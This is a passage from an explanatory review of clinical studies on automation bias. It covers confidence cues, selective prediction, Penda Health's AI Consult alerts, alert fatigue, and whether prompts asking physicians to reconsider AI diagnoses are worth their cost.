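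According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced on the website Syfrah, the main question was whether the cues reduce uncritical acceptance of incorrect recommendations. The abstract provides only indirect evidence on this, because it reports one score for all six cases and no separate results for right and wrong advice. If the cues helped only on the three cases with wrong advice, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. But a green light may also have encouraged physicians to accept correct advice, which would explain part of the gain. The cues could even have made physicians slightly less likely to keep correct advice, as long as they improved detection of wrong advice by more.

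The errors in the study may also have been easier for the traffic light to catch than those in a hospital would be. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations on purpose, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to share them. When an AI makes a mistake on its own, other models are more likely to make the same one, as in the last row of the example. A fairer test would use errors that ChatGPT made by itself and report how often the light was green when the advice was wrong.

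Physicians received both cues together, so it is impossible to tell from the trial which of them worked. The benchmark notice takes far fewer resources because it needs no extra models, but it is the same for every patient and can't be used to identify which cases need attention. Half of the advice was also wrong, so there were far more errors to catch than there would be with a good AI.

The participants had more preparation than many doctors who use chatbots. ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another copy of the registry entry, lists at least ten hours of training on language models as a requirement. It also lists an enrolment of 50, but the researchers eventually randomized 72. Enlarging a trial is harmless if researchers decide to do it before they see any results, but deciding afterwards can make a chance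 finding more likely.

The cues showed physicians where to look and let them decide what to do next. The trial therefore supports warnings, but it is unknown whether requiring a list of alternatives or a written reason when the light turns red would add anything.

### When the AI withholds its answer

Software can hide doubtful advice instead of warning about it. In selective prediction, the AI shows its answer only when the answer is likely to help and otherwise leaves the decision to the clinician. Developers often estimate the benefit by assuming that clinicians who receive no answer will decide as they would without AI.

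Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Most were physicians, and the rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The written cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination, or none. For each case, clinicians estimated the likelihood of each condition and chose which of three matching treatments to give.

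Every clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. An AI model scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 100. For three of the six patients, at least one score was potentially harmful, usually because it was wrong. One group of 125 clinicians saw every score. For the other 134, the software replaced the potentially harmful scores with a message that the model "defers to you".

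The researchers already knew the patients' diagnoses and used them to decide which predictions to hide. The software withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. No hospital could build such an accurate trigger, so the experiment shows how clinicians respond when selective prediction works almost perfectly.

The table covers only the treatment decisions for which the prediction was potentially harmful.

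| Measure (95% confidence interval) | No AI | Harmful predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Unnecessary treatment, when the patient did not have the condition | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| Missed treatment, when the patient had the condition | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |

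Wrong predictions clearly harmed clinicians' decisions. Each treatment is a yes-or-no choice, so the 50% accuracy in the middle column means that clinicians decided against the wrong prediction about half the time, which is roughly how often they detected the error.

Withholding the predictions returned unnecessary treatment to the level seen without AI. Missed treatment stayed about as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, and significantly higher than without AI. Accuracy therefore recovered only partly. The main analysis compared each AI group with unaided decisions, so it did not directly test whether 55% accuracy was better than 50%.

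Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a score as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have paid more attention to the conditions that had scores. Suppose a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure, and the software shows a high score for pneumonia but defers on heart failure. Pneumonia would explain the patient's breathlessness, so the clinician may prescribe antibiotics and not look for another cause. The experiment did not test either possibility.

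The second one resembles premature closure and could easily affect the man with chest pain. If the AI rates a heart attack as likely and defers on dissection, the physician still sees only one named cause. A prompt might work better than silence, such as one requiring her to enter the findings for and against dissection before she continues, but nobody tested that in this experiment.

Experience with AI may reduce the problem. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, missed treatments were 13 percentage points more common with selective prediction than without AI. Among the 78 who had used one, the difference was 2 points. The researchers did not test these subgroups for statistical significance, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. Every clinician saw the three cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice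 could also have affected the comparison. The results are good evidence that withholding a prediction can affect clinicians' decisions, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Interrupting only for serious concerns

AI Consult, a tool at the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, uses a language model to check clinicians' decisions for mistakes, which reverses the usual roles. Its use there tests whether selective interruptions work in a busy clinic, but provides only indirect evidence on whether clinicians catch the AI's mistakes.

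Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Whenever a clinical officer finishes typing in an important field of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns one of three colours:

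- **Green:** a tick shows that the model found no concerns.
- **Yellow:** a bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red:** a pop-up describes a serious concern, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change or keep the decision without giving a reason. If she changes it, the model checks the record again.

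Penda had to adjust the timing and threshold of the alerts. It first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold because clinicians may start to ignore frequent alerts. An earlier version that required clinicians to ask for feedback had reached only about 60% of visits.

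### Fewer errors, after some persuasion

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, though the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The error rates below are calculated from the reported relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. They cover the main study period, which began in March.

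| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The reviewers judged written records, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes instead of better care. They also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

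At first, the alerts had little effect. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, and ran the model silently for clinicians without the tool for comparison. In the first weeks, the share was 35–40% in both groups, which suggests that clinicians with the tool often did not see the alerts or act on them.

Penda then began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Respected staff at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and managers showed each clinician how her rate of unresolved alerts compared with her peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in diagnostic errors had been 6.4% in the first month (interval −5.6 to 17.1), compared with 16.0% in the main period.

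Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda had also fixed delays that made many alerts arrive too late. The clinicians with the most unresolved alerts did not improve, and their rates worsened toward the end. Ranking clinicians by how many alerts they resolve is also risky, because it rewards them for following the AI even when it is wrong. A hospital that used the same method with diagnostic advice could increase automation bias.

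The colours only partly predicted diagnostic errors. Reviewers found such errors in 46.2% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, 35.3% of those that ended with yellow and 20.5% of those that ended with green. A hospital that prompted clinicians only on red would therefore have missed many errors, including some in visits that ended with green. For tests, the colour did not predict errors.

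Two patients died after the model raised alerts that their clinicians did not see or may not have seen. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw a clinician who did not have the tool. The model, whose output was hidden, had raised several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died early in the study, when red alerts did not appear reliably. The model had recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

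### Did patients do better?

In the first study, Penda phoned patients after their visits. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients seen with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients seen without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

In a later trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

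Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but not significantly (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

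The tool did improve the diagnoses and treatment plans that clinicians recorded. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult for diagnosis (interval 1.28 to 2.36) and similar for treatment plans. Better decisions may not change short-term outcomes much in primary care, since about 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure.

Clinicians' response to the alerts may also have limited the benefit. Six family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the response unjustified in 71.6%. Unlike the earlier study, this trial added no incentives for using the tool.

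Clinicians in this trial underused good advice more than they followed bad advice. The reviewers rated only 42 of the 1,000 alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. Some alerts probably helped a lot. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credited the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. But the trial gives no reason to assume that requiring clinicians to acknowledge a rare and usually correct interruption will make them use it well.

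### Testing a trigger silently

A hospital with an AI diagnostic tool could use something like Penda's silent mode to test a trigger before it interrupts anyone. Physicians would work as usual for several months while the software recorded when a prompt would have appeared. Reviewers could then compare those records with the patients' eventual diagnoses to see how many of the AI's errors the trigger caught, how many prompts would have concerned correct advice, and whether the missed errors included dangerous ones, such as an overlooked aortic dissection.

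The hospital could also compare different thresholds on the same patients. If flagging 5% of recommendations caught half of the serious errors and flagging 20% caught nearly all of them, the hospital could decide whether catching the additional errors justified the extra interruptions. A silent test can't show how physicians would respond to the prompts, or whether they would become less careful when none appeared, so measuring those effects requires a trial in which physicians see the prompts.

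## What do the prompts cost in time, effort and correct advice rejected?

A prompt that makes a clinician think again usually adds between half a minute and several minutes to a case. Clinicians also tire of prompts, and in some hospitals they dismiss nearly all pop-up alerts. Prompts can lead clinicians to reject correct advice, which is harder to see than the lost time or fatigue. This problem grows as the AI improves, and encouraging clinicians to think independently may lower accuracy if the AI is more accurate than they are.

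Most measurements of time and fatigue come from medical software without AI or from exercises on written cases. Studies comparing physicians with AI provide more direct evidence about whether a physician's judgement adds anything, but hardly any tested a prompt.

### Seconds to click, minutes to think

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites a large American health system where pop-up alerts appeared 53,106 times a month on the wards and took about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is roughly five seconds per alert, which is too short to reconsider a diagnosis.

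*Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked what primary care physicians did after opening 616 messages that did not interrupt their work. They went straight to the patient's record after about a third of the messages, and spent much longer on those patients than on patients for whom they only read the message.

Two older studies timed doctors who used Isabel, an earlier version of the software in the Swiss emergency departments. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, doctors and students working on simulated cases picked out the important findings and recorded their own decisions before seeing any suggestions, much as in a commit-first workflow. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* timed doctors treating children. A third study, *Learning to diagnose accurately through virtual patients*, gave learners a fixed time to answer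 nine reflection questions that drew on Mamede and Schmidt's work.

| Task | Time per case | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Answer or dismiss a pop-up alert | About 5 seconds on average | Khan and Schnipper |
| Read a message only | Median 15 seconds | *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* |
| Read a message and check the record | Median 64 seconds | *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* |
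| Review suggested diagnoses and revise decisions | Median 1 minute | *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* |
| The same, plus a short survey | Median 1 minute 38 seconds | *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* |
| Answer nine reflection questions | 4 minutes 20 seconds allowed | *Learning to diagnose accurately through virtual patients* |
| Enter findings and own decisions first | Median 6 minutes | *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* |

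Committing first adds less than the full six minutes, because a doctor has to read the case and reach a decision anyway. The extra work is mainly typing. Two comparisons give a closer estimate of the added time. In Kämmer and colleagues' study, students took about half a minute longer per case when they had to list and rank diagnoses. In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians took 57 seconds longer when they answered before the AI, although that difference could be due to chance.

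Older diagnostic software took much more time. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a review of 36 studies, reports 22 to 30 minutes per case for two early programs and up to four hours for a third. A language model can read the notes itself, so most of what a prompt still requires is the physician's own thinking. That thinking is hard to shorten without defeating the prompt's purpose. The prompt helps the man with the torn aorta only if his physician looks again at the two blood pressures, which takes her more than five seconds.

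More time doesn't guarantee better answers. In *Diagnostic Errors*, surgical trainees given a longer time limit spent 68 seconds on each case instead of 52 but made no fewer mistakes.

In a clinic, answering a prompt takes time from the consultation. *Workload and workflow implications*, a review of decision support in general practice, includes a study in which clinicians questioned simulated patients with respiratory infections and spent 12.2% of the visit on the software. At that rate, the patient in a ten-minute appointment would have over a minute less to mention symptoms. A prompt could then leave the physician without some of the information she needs to judge the AI's advice.

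### When clinicians stop reading

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention caused by seeing too many alerts, especially irrelevant ones. Khan and Schnipper cite studies in which intensive-care patients generated about 100 alerts a day and clinicians ignored up to 96% of alerts. Dismissing an alert is not always a mistake, since many are wrong or irrelevant, but the figure shows that a compulsory window can appear thousands of times without changing much.

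Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, including clinicians who received alerts and staff who designed or approved them. A member of the information systems team considered an alert "really good" if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time. One clinician said the sepsis alert had never helped them find a new case. Staff who approved alerts described pressure to err on the side of too many alerts, because a missed event could harm a patient or bring a citation from the hospital's accreditor. Nearly everyone the researchers contacted declined to take part, so the interviews may over-represent people with strong views.

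The interviews also suggest that hospitals find it easier to add alerts than to remove them. Staff said that changing one alert took months of committee meetings and that they had little time to review old ones. A prompt about AI advice would compete with existing alerts for clinicians' attention, and it might stay in place long after a better model had made it unnecessary.

Timing affects how quickly people dismiss an alert. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* tended to dismiss alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they were there to do something else. A prompt that appears when the physician orders anti-clotting drugs is relevant to the decision she is making. But one of the Boston clinicians admitted to clicking through alerts while entering orders in a hurry, so even a well-timed prompt may get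 little attention on a busy shift.

Clinicians can also be inattentive when they write reasons, as the meaningless entries at the two Saudi hospitals showed. A physician with an AI tool can avoid the work even more easily by pasting the AI's explanation into the box. The entry would look thoughtful, and a reviewer might not notice that she had added nothing to it.

### Does the effect last?

Nearly all the experiments on these prompts lasted a single session, so they measured how clinicians responded when the prompts were new, not after several hundred cases, which is what a hospital needs to know. The wider literature has the same weakness. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people, more than half in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's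 behaviour changes as they keep using the tool.

Wang and Baiocchi define several effects that a longer trial could separate. They wrote the definitions for the algorithm's advice, but the same definitions work for a prompt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital measures detection rates three months after introducing one:

- Physicians who have never had the prompt catch 50% of the AI's errors.
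- Physicians who see it for the first time that month catch 65%.
- Physicians who have had it for all three months catch 55%.

The immediate effect of the prompt is a gain of 15 percentage points for someone new to it. After three months of use, the habituation effect reduces that gain by 10 points, so the hospital gets a net gain of 5 points. A one-session trial would have measured only the immediate effect.

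A fourth group would show how physicians perform after the hospital removes the prompt. If physicians who had used it for three months caught 54% of errors on the day it was removed, and those who had never had it caught 50%, the difference would be 4 points. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference the skilling effect. It is positive if practice has taught physicians something and negative if they have come to depend on the prompt.

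To measure all of this, they propose a trial in which some participants always have the tool, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. No such trial of these prompts seems to exist. The nearest evidence is that inappropriate antibiotic prescribing returned after Meeker and colleagues' interventions ended. This suggests that clinicians had not formed a lasting habit from writing justifications, but it doesn't show whether the effect of the justifications would have faded if they had stayed in place.

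### Disliked steps and ways around them

The online workers in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment disliked the most protective designs. The review of diagnosis generators found that users generally rated those tools highly, but high ratings didn't mean they used them. In one study, only 56% of the students assigned to use Isabel on a problem did so. In another, 7.9% of clinicians with open access said they used it more than once a week.

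Clinicians can also avoid a step by not triggering it. In *Diagnostic Reboot*, Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues (2021) told senior residents to use a structured tool to re-examine any patient whose diagnosis was still uncertain 24 hours after admission. Over six months, residents identified 25 such patients in the control period and seven in the period with the tool. They may have been slower to call a diagnosis uncertain once doing so meant extra work, but the difference could have other causes, such as fewer difficult patients.

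A hospital can make a step harder to avoid. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a system that required physicians to phone the laboratory to repeat certain tests. They phoned about only 3% of the blocked orders, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the physicians' time on the phone. Like the antibiotic prompts, though, this system discouraged something that was usually unnecessary. If clinicians had to make a similar call to overrule an AI, they might leave its errors uncorrected.

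The same paper warns that interruptive alerts can delay treatment. Cenacchi and colleagues note that hard stops, which prevent users from continuing until they comply, often lead to unsafe workarounds.

Letting physicians postpone the prompt may not save them time. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, postponing an alert saved clinicians no time compared with completing it, partly because the alert came back. Clinicians also responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to ones that didn't. So a hospital can't easily remove the annoyance of a prompt and keep its effect, though showing it only in selected cases would at least annoy clinicians less often.

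### Right answers abandoned

People who reconsider a diagnosis can abandon a correct one. Lambe and colleagues reported a null result in 186 medical students, but those who completed a reflection exercise changed their first diagnosis in 17% of cases. They corrected 30 wrong diagnoses and abandoned 40 right ones.

| Version of the exercise | Wrong diagnosis corrected | Right diagnosis abandoned |
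|---|---|---|
| Two alternatives requested | 16 | 26 |
| Six alternatives requested | 14 | 14 |

The numbers are too small to show that one version was safer. Students asked for six alternatives named only three on average, so the extra boxes mostly stayed empty. In both versions, about 70% of students' lists included the right diagnosis, but students chose it as their final answer in only about 42% of cases.

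This evidence comes from students working without AI, and physicians may be better at choosing among diagnoses. But the students' first diagnoses were right less than half the time. A good AI is right much more often, so a physician who reconsiders its advice has more chances to reject a correct diagnosis.

The effort of answering the prompts might also affect how a physician responds to the AI's advice. Cenacchi and colleagues cite research in which physicians under heavy mental load were more likely to reject an algorithm's advice, sometimes to the patient's detriment. In Rosbach's study, pathologists under time pressure instead moved closer to the AI's advice. It is therefore hard to predict whether a tired physician asked to fill in another form will reject the advice or defer to it.

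### What if the AI is better than the doctor?

The most serious objection to these prompts is that they protect the physician's judgement when the AI's is better. If an AI is right more often than a physician, it must also be right in most of the disagreements in which one of them is right, as it was in the melanoma study. If a prompt makes the physician overrule the AI more often without helping her tell when it is wrong, each extra override is more likely to harm the patient than to help, and accuracy will fall.

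*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of Everett and colleagues' trial, reported an early result that seemed to support this. In late 2023, 50 US physicians worked through up to six written cases each. Half of the physicians had GPT-4, and half had only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it (adjusted difference 2 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −4 to 8). Physicians took 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it. Both differences could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

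Physicians gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4, even though it diagnosed the cases better on its own than they did. They may have rejected its good advice. They may also never have received it, because they wrote their own requests, while the researchers tested GPT-4 alone with carefully developed ones. Goh and colleagues suspected that the wording of the requests mattered. Physicians later scored higher with Everett and colleagues' custom-built tool, which is consistent with that explanation. The estimate of GPT-4's advantage in the first trial was also imprecise. It was based on three runs of the six cases, and the interval for GPT-4's lead over physicians with conventional resources was 2 to 30 points.

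A stronger version of the objection has since appeared in an August 2026 *JAMA* essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports their argument that having humans correct an AI's errors is likely to make its performance worse. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), they expect AI that outperforms physicians to be ready to work alone on some cognitive tasks by 2030. Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in AI's adoption. Neal Khosla runs the health-care AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

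Their main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better at the task, but gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

That second finding shows only that teams did no better than the AI, not that they did worse. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which seems to describe the same review, adds that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, though teams beat both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits for teams, usually on short-term measures of a task rather than patients' outcomes. These results are consistent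 with teams usually doing better than the physician alone but seldom better than the AI alone.

One reason may be that physicians give the AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. An AI model was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure, yet its help did not improve their accuracy on average. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. A prompt that encourages doubt is unlikely to help physicians who already doubt the AI too much.

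The gap has probably widened with newer models. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* summarises an older meta-analysis of 83 studies, in which AI models' diagnostic accuracy was 52.1%, similar to that of non-expert physicians and 15.8 points below that of experts. The *JAMA* essay cites a comparison in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that reasons at length before answering, put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset. The essay also cites Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, which chooses questions and tests one step at a time and was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 hard cases, at 19.1% lower cost. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reported in October that a peer-reviewed study also found the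 system more accurate than generalist physicians in simulated cases.

### Written cases and real patients

Defenders of the physician's role reply that these comparisons favor the AI. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that most comparisons use simulated vignettes and structured case histories, and don't establish that the AI is safe or effective in real care. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) reports that many of the strongest results come from fixed clinical cases. In such cases, someone has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which findings to write down. In the chest-pain case, the AI has the difference between the two arms only because a nurse measured both.

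The physicians in some of these comparisons also worked under unusual restrictions. Those outperformed by Microsoft's system could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The 15.9% in the o3 comparison appears to be the unaided score of the internists in McDuff and colleagues' study, who scored 24.3% with a search engine. That is still far below 60%, so the restrictions explain only part of the gap.

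Emanuel and his co-authors accept that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Studies closer to practice have other problems. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises a comparison in virtual urgent care for including only the simplest complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary. The AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases, and the physicians who judged the answers knew which came from the AI.

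The reply is a convincing reason to doubt that the AI's lead would be as large at the bedside, but it does not show that physicians would be ahead there. It also has little relevance when a physician types up the case herself and then asks the AI for a diagnosis, because by then both have nearly the same information.

### What the clinician knows and the AI doesn't

Clinicians also often know things that aren't in the record. In Khan and Schnipper's interviews, one clinician described alerts about an allergy to acetaminophen, a common painkiller, in patients who had taken it six times during their last hospital stay. Another described opioids that someone had long ago recorded as an allergy because they made the patient itch. Those alerts followed fixed rules, but a language model that read the same records would start from the same mistakes.

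Some evidence also suggests that physicians contribute judgement as well as facts. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, for instance on cases with atypical features. The man with the torn aorta, whose ECG points to the wrong disease, is one such case.

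A physician's disagreement is worth more when she knows something the AI did not, but this doesn't mean that she is usually right when she disagrees. Rajpurkar's results also suggest that the value of combining the two judgments depends on the case. Working together went best when the clinician was unsure and the AI was confident, and an unsure AI made performance worse. He proposes letting the AI handle the cases it is confident about and showing its advice on the rest only to clinicians who are unsure. Prompting clinicians on every case takes no account of how confident they or the AI are.

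In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji bases his caution on medicine's decades of experience with attempts to improve the quality of care. That is a better reason than patients' preference for physicians, which John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, appealed to when he asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency room. Many people wouldn't, but their preference is little evidence of whether the physician or the AI would find the dissection.

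### Keeping in practice

The third reply is that a commit-first workflow might slow the loss of diagnostic skill, because it makes physicians keep diagnosing for themselves. Physicians who rely on AI may get worse at diagnosis, which would leave them less able to catch its errors or to work when it is unavailable. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented a loss of skill among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

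Emanuel and his co-authors use the same evidence to argue the reverse. If physicians who work with AI lose their skill, they will become worse supervisors, and their corrections will do more harm. Which argument is stronger depends on whether the loss can be prevented. The endoscopists' experience suggests that using AI can erode a skill, at least one that involves spotting things in an image. It does not show that a prompt would have preserved the skill, and no trial seems to have tested that. A suitable trial would take the AI away after some months and compare physicians who had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's with those who had simply read the AI's answers. This would measure Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect separately for each workflow.

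If the benefit is real, a hospital might get it with less time and effort by having physicians diagnose without AI on some days or in a sample of cases, rather than interrupting them every time.

### A break-even calculation

A worked example shows how a few quantities together determine whether a prompt is worth its costs. All the figures are invented except the extra time, which comes from Everett and colleagues' trial. No published trial seems to report how much one of these prompts changes both how often clinicians catch wrong advice and how often they keep correct advice.

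In 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong in 100 and right in 900. The prompt raises the share of wrong answers that physicians reject from 50% to 65%, so they reject 15 more. It also lowers the share of correct answers they accept from 95% to 93%, so they reject 18 more of those. The prompt adds 57 seconds per case, or about 16 hours in total, which is roughly an hour for each additional error caught.

If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the prompt makes things slightly worse. The result changes with the AI's error rate:

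| AI errors in 1,000 cases | Extra wrong answers rejected | Extra correct answers rejected | Break-even harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 19.6 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 19 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 15 | 18 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 30 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 60 | 12 | 0.2 |

The last column shows how many times worse accepting a wrong answer must be than rejecting a correct one for the prompt to do more good than harm, ignoring time. If the two harms are equal, the prompt breaks even at an AI error rate of about 12%. If missing a dissection is ten times as bad as briefly delaying treatment for a heart attack, the prompt breaks even at about 1.3%. So the same prompt could be worth using before giving anti-clotting drugs but not before prescribing a cream for a rash, even if the AI were equally accurate in both cases.

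In general, a prompt is worthwhile if:

**e × D × W > (1 − e) × R × C + T**

Here, e is the AI's error rate, D is the rise in the detection rate, and R is the fall in the retention rate. W is the average harm prevented by rejecting a wrong answer, C is the average harm done by rejecting a correct one, and T is the cost of the extra time per case. W, C and T must be in the same units.

Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, W is 10 units and C is 3. Over 1,000 cases, the prompt prevents 150 units of harm and causes 54, a net benefit of 96. Answering it takes 16 hours in total, so the net benefit is 6 units an hour. If a physician could prevent more than 6 units of harm by spending an hour on something else, such as seeing patients who are waiting, the prompt isn't worth the time. Prompting her in only a tenth of cases would cut the time to about 1.6 hours, but would preserve the benefit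 only if those were the cases where the prompt prevents harm.

W is easy to overestimate, because rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the physician then finds a better one. The objection based on the AI's accuracy also applies here. The next table uses the original 1,000 cases and assumes that a physician who rejects a correct answer ends up with a wrong one.

| Final diagnoses correct in 1,000 cases | Accept all AI advice | No prompt | Prompt |
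|---|---|---|---|
| Every rejected error leads to the right diagnosis | 900 | 905 | 902 |
| Half of them do | 900 | 880 | 870 |

In the first row, the physician gets slightly more diagnoses right than the AI, and the prompt removes some of that improvement. In the second, she would get more right by accepting all of the AI's advice, and the prompt lowers her total further. These totals count every diagnosis equally, though. If the extra errors caught were mostly dissections and the extra refusals mostly led to a repeat blood test, patients could be better off with 870 correct diagnoses than with 900.

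The calculation also assumes that D and R don't vary with the AI's error rate, but they probably do. A physician who sees one error in 50 cases may check less carefully than one who sees one in five. Fatigue would change the result too. If it shrank the gain in detection from 15 points to 5 after a few months while retention stayed at 93%, the prompt would catch five extra errors for every 18 correct answers lost. A missed error would then have to be at least 3.6 times as harmful as a needless refusal for the hospital to keep the prompt.
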